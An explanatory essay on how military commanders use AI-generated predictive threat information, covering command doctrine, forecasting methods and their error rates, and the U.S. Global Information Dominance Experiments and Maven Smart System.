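# The human role in military command when AI supplies predictive threat information

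## What do commanders do, and what is predictive threat information?

Military command is the authority to decide what an armed force will do and to give the orders, together with responsibility for the result. Commanders have incomplete knowledge of the enemy, and much of the work in any headquarters goes into filling the gaps. Staff officers collect reports from patrols, radars, aircraft and radio intercepts, work out what they mean, and tell the commander what the enemy might do next. Several armed forces now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. Some of the software finds and labels things that are already there, such as a tank in a satellite image. Other software produces predictive threat information, which is an estimate of what an adversary will do, where and when. To act on it, commanders may have to commit soldiers, ammunition and time to meet something that may never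 happen.

### Command, control and the staff

Command and control, often abbreviated to C2, are different kinds of work. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the authority a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Control is the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission in line with the commander's intent, which is a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller et al., 2024) defines command as making decisions and ordering action, and control as monitoring and influencing that action. For example, a colonel exercises command by ordering a battalion to hold a river line, and a staff officer exercises control by noticing that the battalion is running two hours late and rerouting a fuel convoy to help it.

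The Army calls command more art than science, and control more science than art because it deals with measurable things such as movement rates and fuel consumption. It also insists that command is personal, held by one individual and never by a headquarters or a committee. A commander who delegates authority stays responsible for how the subordinate uses it. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Meaningful Human Command*, treats responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has, and deciding and leading as things a commander does. This distinction is useful when a headquarters adopts software, because software that helps a commander decide doesn't change the commander's responsibility, authority or accountability.

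Commanders choose a course of action, meaning one possible plan for carrying out the mission, and change it as events unfold. Before that, they judge whether and when a decision is needed. They also decide what they need to know. In the American system described in *Joint Intelligence* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2013), the commander approves the "priority intelligence requirements", a ranked list of questions about the enemy that a coming decision depends on. The intelligence staff breaks each question into smaller items of information that a patrol or drone could collect. It also lists the enemy's possible courses of action and identifies the most likely and the most dangerous. Operations and planning staffs draw up friendly courses of action, test them against the enemy's in a war game, and identify when and where an event would force the commander to make a decision.

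The staff's view of the enemy is advice to the commander. General Walter Krueger, who led the U.S. Sixth Army in the Second World War, held that a commander was entitled to hear the intelligence officer's opinion on the enemy's most likely move but was free to reject it.

### Two messages at a brigade headquarters

Suppose a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, is defending a stretch of river. A drone operator reports "vehicles seen at the crossing" to its headquarters. This is observed information, a report of something that has happened or is happening. A screen at the headquarters then shows "attack in this sector within 24 hours, 15 per cent". This is predictive threat information. It includes an event (an attack), a place (this sector), a forecast horizon, meaning how far ahead the prediction reaches (24 hours), and a probability (15 per cent), which a model has computed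 from past and current data. If the model's probabilities are sound, about fifteen in every hundred such messages are followed by an attack in the sector within 24 hours.

The vehicles the drone operator reported could be farm tractors or decoys, but the brigade can send a second drone to check. Nobody can check a forecast of tomorrow's attack this way, and even a day without an attack would not prove the 15 per cent estimate wrong. In 1992 Colin Powell, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told his intelligence staff to tell him what they knew, what they did not know and what they thought, and to "always distinguish which is which". The drone report belongs with what they know and the forecast with what they think, but a digital map can show both as red symbols of the same size.

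Prediction in military intelligence predates AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish intelligence from the other information a commander receives by its estimate of what comes next. Their earlier manual, *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Joint Intelligence Preparation of the Battlespace* (2000), is a guide to identifying the enemy's possible courses of action and testing friendly plans against them. A brigade intelligence officer with a paper map would also have had a view on whether the enemy would cross. The officer would probably have said "unlikely, but watch the bridge", and the commander could have asked why.

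### Where a prediction enters the commander's thinking

Two models of decision making recur in writing on this subject. One is the OODA loop, in which the U.S. Air Force colonel John Boyd described fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Observing means taking in what is happening, and orienting means making sense of it in the light of experience and expectation. The decision and action that follow change the situation, and the cycle starts again. Boyd cared about relative speed. According to a chart in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), a side that works at a faster rhythm than its adversary, or gets inside the adversary's cycle, becomes unpredictable to it. The adversary becomes confused because it can no longer form a mental picture that fits what is going on.

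According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was using the phrase "OODA loop" by the mid-1970s without writing down what the loop was. He still described it as a straight sequence of four steps in 1989, and needed a sketch of it only in the early 1990s, for a last briefing. The loop is better treated as a way of talking about tempo rather than as a tested account of how officers think. It has nonetheless become the standard argument for military AI. *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), describes current investment as based on the presumption that AI will make the loop both faster and better.

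Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineering association, credits Endsley's 1995 paper with the formal definition. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the elements in the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. At the river, an officer perceives vehicles, comprehends that they are bridging trucks well forward of their usual position, and projects that somebody may be about to build a bridge. Projection has been part of the definition since 1995, so an officer who stopped at comprehension had incomplete situation awareness even then.

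The drone report enters at "observe", and the staff still has to do the orienting. The staff also has to read the forecast, but the software has already done much of the orienting. In Endsley's terms, the officer receives level three without having gone through levels one and two, and has to work backwards to find out which trucks, or which radio silence, the 15 per cent is based on.

### Capability, intention and the practice of warning

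Intelligence officers distinguish between an enemy's capabilities, or what it can do, and its intentions, or what it means to do. The capabilities of an enemy across a river might include bridging equipment, two battalions within an hour's drive and three days of ammunition. The question of intention is whether its commander has chosen this sector, or has chosen anything yet. A traditional rule told intelligence officers to estimate capabilities and not intentions, because a commander who prepares for what the enemy can do is protected if the enemy changes its mind.

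Korea in 1950 is the usual example given to support the rule. United Nations forces advanced towards the Chinese border that autumn, although their intelligence services knew of large Chinese forces across it in Manchuria. President Truman and General MacArthur gave more weight to their belief that China probably did not intend to intervene than to its visible ability to do so. Chinese troops were in Korea by late October, and a month later they launched a massive offensive.

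No brigade has enough soldiers to cover everything an enemy could do, so somebody has to decide which possibilities to guard against. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore ask intelligence staffs to assess the full range of enemy capabilities, but say their work is most useful when it deals with the future and with intent. They acknowledge that predicting intent involves more unknowns than counting tanks, that the enemy may be running a deception plan, and that over-cautious officers tend to avoid the task altogether. Capabilities and intent also aren't entirely separate. Moving bridging trucks up to a river takes effort and exposes them to fire, so the move is some evidence that the enemy intends to use them, or badly wants to look as if it does.

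The brigade's 15 per cent mixes the two. The software uses data about trucks and ammunition to predict what the other side will do, but it has no more access to the enemy commander's mind than a human analyst has.

The older practice closest to such forecasts is indications and warning, the branch of intelligence that watches for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. (The Joint Chiefs of Staff shortened the term to "warning" in 2013.) Analysts list indicators, which are steps that an enemy would have to take, or would probably take, before attacking. A report that one of these steps is under way is an indication, and the warning is the judgement that analysts draw from all the indications together. In the 2015 Trajectory Magazine article *The Missing Pieces*, the U.S. Army intelligence adviser Collin Agee recalls Cold War indicators such as Soviet units loading ammunition or moving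 artillery closer to the forces it would support. "Vehicles seen at the crossing" would have gone on the same sort of list.

Analysts could hold all the necessary reports and still fail to put them together. On 1 January 1945 the Luftwaffe attacked Allied airfields in Belgium and destroyed several hundred aircraft. The intelligence staff of the U.S. 12th Army Group found afterwards that it had held enough information to warn its commander. Intercepted signals had given the name of an operation, Bodenplatte, without indicating what it was. An interrogation report elsewhere in the headquarters recorded that a captured Luftwaffe clerk had described Bodenplatte as a plan to use large numbers of low-flying aircraft. The secrecy rules around the intercepts had helped to keep the two pieces of information apart.

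Machine learning can most obviously help with connecting scattered reports. A program can compare every new report with every old one, faster than any watch officer could. It can also learn from past cases which combinations of signs came before attacks, whereas in the older method an analyst listed the signs and weighed them by judgement. And it can attach a number to the result and revise it hourly. Kevin O'Connell, a consultant and lecturer, told Trajectory Magazine that experts used to consider a handful of futures, often a good one, a bad one and one that continued current trends, while people working with computers can now consider thousands or perhaps millions.

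All of this assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a pattern can also fit innocent people. The data scientist Kirk Borne gives an example in the same article. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies saw the hijackers as a group of roughly twenty young men from an Arab country, travelling together on one-way tickets bought with one credit card. The Egyptian football team could match the same description, and an official relying on it might arrest them.

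### AI decision-support systems, and four things they produce

Forecasts of this kind usually reach a headquarters inside a larger piece of software, an AI decision-support system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find no single clean definition in the literature and offer one by function. Such a system does six things:

- it ingests data of many kinds (sensor reports, weather, logistics records, social media) and keeps them in one knowledge base;
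- it generates insights from that base to suit each user's role;
- it enables users to build their own displays and reports;
- it automates some of the steps that carry out a decision;
- it shares the knowledge base with other authorised users;
- it interfaces directly with existing military systems, so that nobody retypes the data.

The list includes both command and control. Generating insights is part of command because it informs a decision that the commander has yet to make. Automating steps is part of control. For example, the U.S. Army's Maven Smart System, the best-known American system of this kind, passes target details and fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them.

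The six-part test suits a platform like Maven but is too strict for prediction, because a program that only forecasts attacks would fail it and still change what the commander reads. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes such systems more broadly, as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. Hepworth and colleagues point out that some military AI only merges sensor data into a common picture, without predicting or recommending anything.

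None of these is an autonomous weapon, which can itself select a target and apply force to it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, treats decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons because they raise problems that the international talks on those weapons have hardly touched. It wants states to consider whether decision-support systems need their own process.

Public debate tends to blur a further set of distinctions, between the different things a decision-support system can put on the screen.

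| Output | What it tells the staff | At the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | What is there now | Six vehicles, probably bridging trucks |
| Prediction | What the enemy will do | Attack in this sector within 24 hours, 15 per cent |
| Target nomination | What the brigade might strike | The bridging trucks, proposed for artillery |
| Plan generation | What the brigade might do | Three ways to move the reserve battalion |

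Most of the argument about military AI concerns target nomination. Israel's Gospel and Lavender, two of the systems that journalists have covered most, support targeting. The everyday uses described in the ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) are identifying people and objects, matching weapons to targets, and estimating harm to civilians. Estimating harm is a kind of forecasting, but it predicts the effects of one's own weapons. A nomination is a claim about the present, for instance that a certain building is a command post, and if it is false the wrong people may die within minutes. A false forecast of enemy action can keep a battalion awake unnecessarily or leave a sector thinly defended when the enemy attacks.

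The outputs overlap in practice, which is one reason people confuse them. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's example of what a system could generate for a corps-level artillery officer, a single line covers likely threats, the priority for engaging them and the units best placed to do it. Generated plans can also contain predictions. McDowell and colleagues, mostly researchers at the U.S. Army's own laboratory, imagine software that almost instantly proposes courses of action and gives each a probability of success that takes into account what the enemy might do. A commander who picks the highest-scoring plan therefore relies on a forecast of the enemy's behaviour, even if nobody in the headquarters has examined that forecast separately.

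## How does software predict what an enemy will do?

The 15 per cent on the brigade's screen could have come from several kinds of program, each working over a different timescale. Air-defence software projects a moving object's path seconds or minutes ahead. Software that watches for unusual activity may alert a headquarters days before an attack, but without identifying what is about to happen. Other programs infer an enemy's probable goal from its movements, and statistical and language models estimate the odds of events weeks away.

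### Extrapolating tracks and ranking threats

The simplest prediction assumes that a moving object will carry on as it is. Radar measures the object's position several times, and software calculates its velocity, multiplies that by time, and adds the result to the current position. This works best on objects that can't change course. Once a short-range rocket has burned its fuel, gravity and air resistance determine where it will land, so a computer can calculate the impact point while the rocket is still in the air.

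Israel's Iron Dome missile-defence system uses each rocket's predicted path to decide which rockets to ignore. Its radar detects rockets up to about 45 miles away, and its control unit works out whether each one is heading for a populated area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iron Dome* reports that Hamas tried to fire more than 1,500 rockets at Israel during the 2012 fighting and that only 400 counted as threats. The Israeli government says the system intercepted 85 per cent of those.

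A pilot can change course, so software for defending against aircraft adds a second step, ranking the threats. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007), a review of such systems, describes two criteria that intelligence officers have long used, capability and intent. Capability covers the aircraft's weapons, the size of its formation and its distance from whatever the battery is protecting. Signs of intent include speed, heading, altitude, attempts to avoid detection and emissions from the radar that aims its weapons.

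Designers can turn these signs into rules. In *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, a 2019 paper on air defence, an aircraft at one extreme is a low threat because it is far away, slow, flying high, of a less lethal type and on reconnaissance, while one at the other extreme is a high threat because it is close, fast, flying low, very lethal and on a strike mission. The software handles the cases in between with fuzzy logic, which lets an aircraft count as partly "close". Users also set a "conflict level" between 0 for peacetime and 1 for full-scale war. This changes how the software classifies intent, so the same aircraft on the same path can rank higher after a user changes the setting. The software labels each threat low, medium or high, but doesn't show an operator how often aircraft with that label go on to attack.

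Recognising a manoeuvre can let software predict a little further ahead. In a later design, Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, divide an air attack into approach, manoeuvre, attack and getaway. A program that recognises the manoeuvre before a dive can predict a weapon release soon afterwards. But it needs templates of how enemy pilots fly, and Roux and van Vuuren describe data on enemy manoeuvres and doctrine as "near impossible to obtain".

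### Detecting departures from normal activity

Anomaly detection starts from a record of ordinary activity and flags whatever doesn't fit. Much of the open research is about ships, because they broadcast their position, speed and course over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio system that produces more than 500 million messages a day.

Some detectors use fixed thresholds. *A Novel Evaluation Metric for Unsupervised Learning in AIS-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists four signs of an anomaly: a reported speed that disagrees with the speed implied by successive positions, a jump no ship could make, a long gap in transmission, and an improbable turn. Other detectors learn what normal traffic looks like. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. After training on ordinary traffic,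 it rebuilds strange tracks less accurately than ordinary ones, so the detector flags tracks with large errors. *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) adds context such as the type of vessel, because a fishing pattern is normal for a trawler but odd for a cargo ship.

U.S. Northern Command tried a military version in 2021, in the third of its Global Information Dominance Experiments. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, told reporters that staff set parameters, a change in the data triggers an alert, and someone then points another sensor, such as a satellite, at the place. He said this gave days of warning, where staffs had been used to minutes and hours. The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reported the briefing, gives no figures for correct or false alerts, so the claim of days of warning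 is based on VanHerck's impression of the experiment.

Strictly speaking, an anomaly alert describes only what is happening now. *Redefining Maritime Anomaly Detection via Equation-Grounded Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) discusses a widely used list of five suspicious behaviours at sea: leaving standard routes, unexpected AIS activity, arriving at an unexpected port, closing on another vessel and entering a restricted area. A captain might do several of these simply because of engine trouble. An anomaly detector can catch a sign that is on no analyst's list of indicators, but an analyst then has to work out what it means and make the forecast.

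### Inferring what the enemy intends

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and signs with probabilities attached to the links. Suppose the brigade's staff put the chance of a planned river crossing at 5 per cent before any reports came in. Suppose also that bridging trucks move forward before 60 per cent of planned crossings, and on 10 per cent of occasions when no crossing is planned, perhaps for training. When a drone sees the trucks, Bayes' rule gives

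P(crossing | trucks) = (0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

so the estimate rises from 5 to 24 per cent. If the enemy's radios then go silent, and silence is twice as likely before a crossing as otherwise, the figure becomes 39 per cent. This last step treats the two signs as independent. If a training exercise would explain both the trucks and the silence, the calculation has counted one piece of evidence twice, and the network needs a link to represent the exercise. The 60 and the 10 also have to come from somewhere, which in practice means past cases or an expert's guess.

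Liang, Ahmad and Godsill (2023), in *Joint Object Tracking and Intent Recognition*, apply the same reasoning to movement. They model a drone as if its unknown destination were pulling it along. In one dimension,

change in velocity = η(r − x)dt − ρv dt + random disturbance

where x is the drone's position, v its velocity and r the destination, while η sets the strength of the pull and ρ the drag. Their program keeps many guesses about r, gives more weight to those that fit each new radar measurement, and allows for the destination changing in mid-flight. The combined weight of the guesses inside a protected area is the probability that the drone is going there.

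The program was tested on recordings from a drone-detection radar near the port of Antwerp, with an artificial protected zone drawn around the radar. For one object, the estimated probability that it would enter the zone passed 50 per cent as much as 20 to 30 seconds before it did. The program also correctly judged that another object posed no threat. That warning is useful to an operator ready to use a jammer. But the program only infers where an object is going, and a lost hobbyist's drone may take the same route as an attacker's.

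Bayes' rule makes the staff divide the whole 100 per cent between "crossing" and "no crossing", even when they have almost no evidence. Evidential networks let them leave part of it unassigned to show how much they don't know. An Australian defence research report, *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, concludes that such networks are more likely to give realistic threat rankings for warships but require much harder mathematics.

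Game search predicts an enemy's actions from its interests. The program lists the moves open to each side, simulates the results, and assumes, as a chess program does, that the enemy will choose its best move given the likely reply. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed a system called RAID along these lines. The number of possibilities limits how far ahead such a program can look. If each side has ten options per turn, there are a million possible sequences after three turns each.

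Chess programs also have the rules and the winning conditions built in. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) sets out what a military program would have to represent, including the enemy's doctrine, morale, supplies, cultural biases and beliefs about friendly forces. If the program gets these wrong, it will find a plan that works against the modelled enemy but may fail against the real one. Even a correct model of the enemy commander may not predict what the enemy's units do, because units sometimes disobey orders or act out of fear, as Roux and van Vuuren point out.

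### Forecasting events from past cases

In the 1980s the Swedish navy was hunting what it believed were foreign submarines, and sighting reports reached about 1,000 a year. *Applying Data Mining and Machine Learning Techniques to Submarine Intelligence Analysis* (Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson, 1997) describes an early attempt to learn from sequences of such reports. The program divided the map into squares. A rule might be that reports from square I4, then F4, then E5, at certain intervals, would be followed by one from E7 two intervals later. A genetic algorithm, which varies rules and keeps those that score well, searched for the best ones. Narrow rules were seldom right, while broad rules covering several squares and times were right more often but less useful to the navy, so the scoring balanced accuracy against usefulness.

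In a simulation with simulated reports, the program had at best a 54 per cent chance of a correct prediction, accurate to within 5 kilometres and 48 minutes. The real reports were far messier. Roughly 80 per cent were human observations, most of them by civilians. The researchers checked whether sightings rose simply because more people were at the coast, and found no difference between workdays and weekends. In 1995 a government commission concluded that nobody could state how many of the observations were credible. There was therefore no reliable record against which to check a prediction.

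Modern statistical forecasters use larger and better-labelled records. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested predictions of escalation, meaning that deaths in a country's armed conflict would exceed 130 per cent of their recent level in the next 30 days. One method was logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its eleven inputs included total deaths, the number of violent events and whether the last fortnight had been worse than the one before. The weights were fitted to 968 past cases in 22 countries, and the model was then tested on 660 later ones, of which 132 were escalations. It predicted about 59 per cent of these escalations. About 30 per cent of its warnings were correct, so a warning raised the probability of escalation only from 20 per cent to about 30 per cent.

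The regression still beat two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both old by 2026. Nemkova gave them only the name of the country and the dates, and their predictions followed each country's reputation. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least press coverage. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, so it missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. Adding recent counts of violent events to the prompts made both models' overall results worse.

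Current systems do much more research before they answer. Cassi AI's forecasting system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it for relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final probability.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecaster's record is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 15 per cent scores 0.0225 on a day without an attack and 0.7225 on a day with one. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

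Calibration is a narrower test, in which an evaluator groups forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's figure with how often the event happened. A forecaster can pass this test and still be useless. If attacks come on one day in a hundred, somebody who says "1 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an excellent Brier score of 0.0099, but never warns of an attack. This is why *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models with a reference forecast that gives the base rate, meaning how often such events happen overall, regardless of the question.

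*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026) tested six versions of a forecaster built on Llama 3.3, using 310 cases from five countries at war and a 14-day horizon. The best version predicted 68 per cent of escalations, against 39 per cent for the simplest. But after recalibration of the probabilities, all six versions had Brier scores of 0.165 or 0.166 (lower is better). Escalation occurred in 21 per cent of the cases, so forecasting a 21 per cent probability every time would also have scored 0.166.

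AI has quickly become better at forecasting the answers to general questions about world events. In 2025, the best model in Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

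Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what that parity means. Its main objection is that the human scores date from 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer. The parity is also hard to interpret because many of the questions come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, human or machine, had clearly beaten the price it was shown.

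*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. The models could search only material published before that date and could not see market prices. The best, GPT-6 Astra, had a squared error about 31 per cent lower than that of a constant 50 per cent forecast. On the 54 questions that had a market price, the leading models matched the market's accuracy. Calibration varied more than accuracy did. GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities were off by about 6 percentage points on average, while those of Claude Opus 5.5, which was nearly as accurate overall, were off by about 11.

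The models were weak on geopolitical questions. Searching for information improved every model's overall score, but on these questions it helped little on average, or did harm, probably because the available coverage was largely commentary and rival predictions. A brigade staff would have secret reports that these models lacked, but it would be asking about one stretch of river, with no market price and little news coverage to consult.

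### Why error grows with the horizon

Small errors in a track grow over time. If a radar's estimate of a ship's speed is off by one knot, the predicted position will be off by one nautical mile after an hour, and any turn adds to the error. Extra information helps less as the errors grow. In *EnvShip* (2026), data about a ship's surroundings cut the average position error by 9 to 13 per cent over the first ten minutes, but by only 2 per cent over an hour.

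A longer horizon also gives the enemy more time to make decisions. A pilot in a dive has few choices over the next ten seconds, but over the next week an enemy commander may receive new orders, run short of fuel or find out that the brigade has moved its reserve. The further away the day, the less today's signs help to predict it, and the closer a well-calibrated forecast should be to the base rate.

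A forecast is more likely to be right if it covers a longer period. "An attack within 30 days" is more probable than "an attack within 24 hours", so a system that makes only 30-day forecasts may have an impressive record. Like the Swedish program's broad rules, such forecasts are right more often but less useful to somebody deciding where to put a battalion tonight.

### Why most warnings can be false

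Suppose a system catches 90 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of days without an attack. The table shows the results over 1,000 sector-days (one sector watched for one day) on a quiet front and on an active one.

| | Quiet front | Active front |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an attack | 10 | 100 |
| Days without an attack | 990 | 900 |
| True warnings | 9 | 90 |
| False warnings | about 50 | 45 |
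| Chance that a warning is right | about 15 per cent | 67 per cent |

The software is the same in both columns. The quiet front has so many days without an attack that false alarms on just 5 per cent of them outnumber true warnings five to one. To make half the warnings there correct, the engineers would have to cut that rate to about 0.9 per cent without missing any more attacks.

A warning that is right 15 per cent of the time is still informative, because it raises the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 15, while a day without a warning lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. What a commander should do about a warning depends on how much harm a wasted alert or a missed attack would do. But an officer who hears that the system "catches 90 per cent of attacks" may well think that 90 per cent of its warnings are right, when only 15 per cent are. The base rate of attacks can also rise suddenly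 when an offensive begins, and a model trained on data from a quiet year will then understate the danger.

### Few cases, missing data and an enemy who adapts

The calculation assumed that the 90 per cent rate was accurate. On the quiet front, that rate would be based on detecting nine attacks out of ten, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 55 and nearly 100 per cent. Adding data from other wars helps only if those wars are similar. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) gives figures showing that 77 countries had at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025, but Ukraine alone had 57,166, so a model trained on the combined data would draw heavily on one kind of war.

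Much of the necessary data never reaches the software. *The Predictive Turn* (Grajales, 2025), a U.S. Army logistics officer's account of predictive tools, reports that platoons, companies and battalions often struggle to collect and combine their own data, which makes the models less accurate. A vice-president of the defence software company Systematic told the publisher Janes that restrictions on collection and classification also make it hard to get enough defence data for training (Ebbutt, 2022).

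Models can also fail when the setting changes, even without an enemy. In *Protocol before progress*, Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026) trained neural networks on ship tracks from Danish waters and the U.S. Gulf Coast, then tested them on parts of each region left out of the training data. Networks that used absolute map positions made errors five to eight times as large as those from simply assuming constant speed and direction. They had in effect memorised where ships go. A version that used positions relative to the ship's last report had errors at most 1.2 times as large as the simple method's. An army presents the same problem, perhaps deliberately, when it changes its routes or replaces trucks with small drones.

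An enemy can deceive prediction software by corrupting its input data. A crew can switch off their ship's AIS transmitter, which looks the same in the data as a broken one. Someone ashore can broadcast false satellite-navigation signals, so that ships report false positions without their crews intending it. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) counts 17,936 episodes of anomalous tracks on 2,663 vessels in just over two months from late November 2024. Interference is hard to distinguish from other faults. Around the Canary Islands, the number of vessels affected at the monthly peak was 7 by the strictest criteria and 403 by the loosest.

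In the river example, sighting bridging trucks raised the estimate from 5 to 24 per cent because the trucks seldom moved forward without a planned crossing. The enemy could exploit this by sending them forward as a feint. If the trucks then appeared just as often when no crossing was planned, the correct estimate after a sighting would be 5 per cent again. The software would keep showing 24 per cent until somebody noticed and changed the numbers it uses.

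Updating the model also creates a risk. The same Systematic executive said that users have to keep teaching such software a "new normal" as conditions change. An enemy could exploit this by driving its trucks to the riverbank every week for two months, until the brigade's software learns that this is routine, and then crossing in the ninth week.

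## How are these systems being introduced into headquarters?

Most of this software has reached headquarters through exercises. A few users try it on a narrow task, engineers change it, more units ask for it, and formal training and doctrine come later. The United States has published the most about this process. Its early-warning experiments in 2020 and 2021 tested alerts that flag unusual activity. The Maven Smart System began as a tool for finding targets, and every U.S. combatant command (a top-level headquarters for a region or a function such as transport) now uses it.

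### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

U.S. Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, ran the Global Information Dominance Experiments with NORAD, the air-defence command that the United States shares with Canada. According to NORAD and USNORTHCOM's *NORAD, USNORTHCOM lead 3rd Global Information Dominance Experiment*, they began in December 2020 with a digital table-top exercise in which staffs from four other combatant commands worked with AI alerts about the movements of a major power's forces. The second, in March 2021, involved all the combatant commands and added live flights and data from the armed services' own systems. The third, on 8–15 July 2021, covered early warning, blocked supply routes and a program called Matchmaker, which proposed ways to respond to a crisis.

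Breaking Defense reported in *NORTHCOM Head To Press DoD Leaders For AI Tools* that the software came in three parts. One combined data from different radars, one merged sensor reports with other sources such as social media, and one gave the commands a shared three-dimensional virtual battlefield. None of this needed new sensors. General Glen VanHerck, who headed both Northern Command and NORAD, said staffs had left about 98 per cent of the data from one chain of radars unanalysed, and that a program called Pathfinder now processed all of it.

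In the Pentagon transcript *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), VanHerck illustrates an alert with a car park at a place that matters to a competitor. Software learns how many cars are usually there, and an unusual change prompts staff to look more closely by satellite.

VanHerck's claim that this gave "days" of warning rests partly on removing a delay and partly on an inference that unusual activity comes days before a military move. The satellite image or radar return already existed, but an analyst might not have looked at it for some time, and software could now process it within minutes. He illustrated the benefit to Breaking Defense with Russia's build-up near Ukraine in March 2021, asking what diplomats could have done with three more days' notice. He called this scenario hypothetical and said that Washington had in fact only been able to react.

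The experiments showed that staffs from 11 commands could work on the same data in the same software, and that a change in activity could prompt a closer look by satellite. VanHerck said his command had been using such alerts for over a year. He also doubted that any of the technology was new, since companies such as Amazon already pooled data this way. The briefing and the official account don't establish the alerts' value as warning, because they give no count of true, false or missed alerts and don't show when analysts would have noticed the same changes without the software. Much of the experiment is classified, according to the Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021). Car parks also fill up for training courses and football matches, so on a quiet front most such alerts could easily be false.

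VanHerck had no authority to buy the software for other commands and hoped to hand it over to someone who did. Project Maven, one of his partners in the experiments, was already taking a different approach.

### A weak first test, then 20 people for 2,000

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect and track objects in footage from drones, aircraft and satellites. In a demonstration covered by DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the original problem was that analysts who stare at a screen for 16 hours get tired and miss things.

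The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, grew out of that project at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for rapid deployments. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". The corps started an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon with one narrow task. Software searched images of a wide area for possible targets, and the staff passed those targets digitally to a unit that could fire, as General John Cogbill described in a talk reported by MeriTalk (2024).

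The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work at the corps, said it showed "the art of the possible". By 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose and attacked targets.

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, used interviews and a visit to one of the exercises to reconstruct what happened in between. Developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release, timed to match the exercises. O'Callaghan set them goals rather than fixed requirements, and Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the corps could target, not by software milestones. At least 21 companies took part, and an integrator added or dropped them as needed. Exercises started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Once, soldiers noticed that an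 algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

The best-known result compares the corps with the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American history. Probasco reports that the corps matched that cell's performance on urgent targets with roughly 20 people in its own cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. This wording leaves it unclear whether both figures count the same jobs, and the corps was firing at practice targets while the 2003 cell was working in a war. The comparison is good evidence that software can remove a great deal of copying, searching and telephoning, but it doesn't measure whether the targets were the right ones.

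The corps also became faster and can now pass a target digitally in under a minute, Cogbill said in remarks reported by C4ISRNET. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### From one corps to every combatant command

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir, initially to cover five combatant commands. A year later it raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Palantir's system had 20,000 active users in 2025, and by early 2026 every combatant command had licences.

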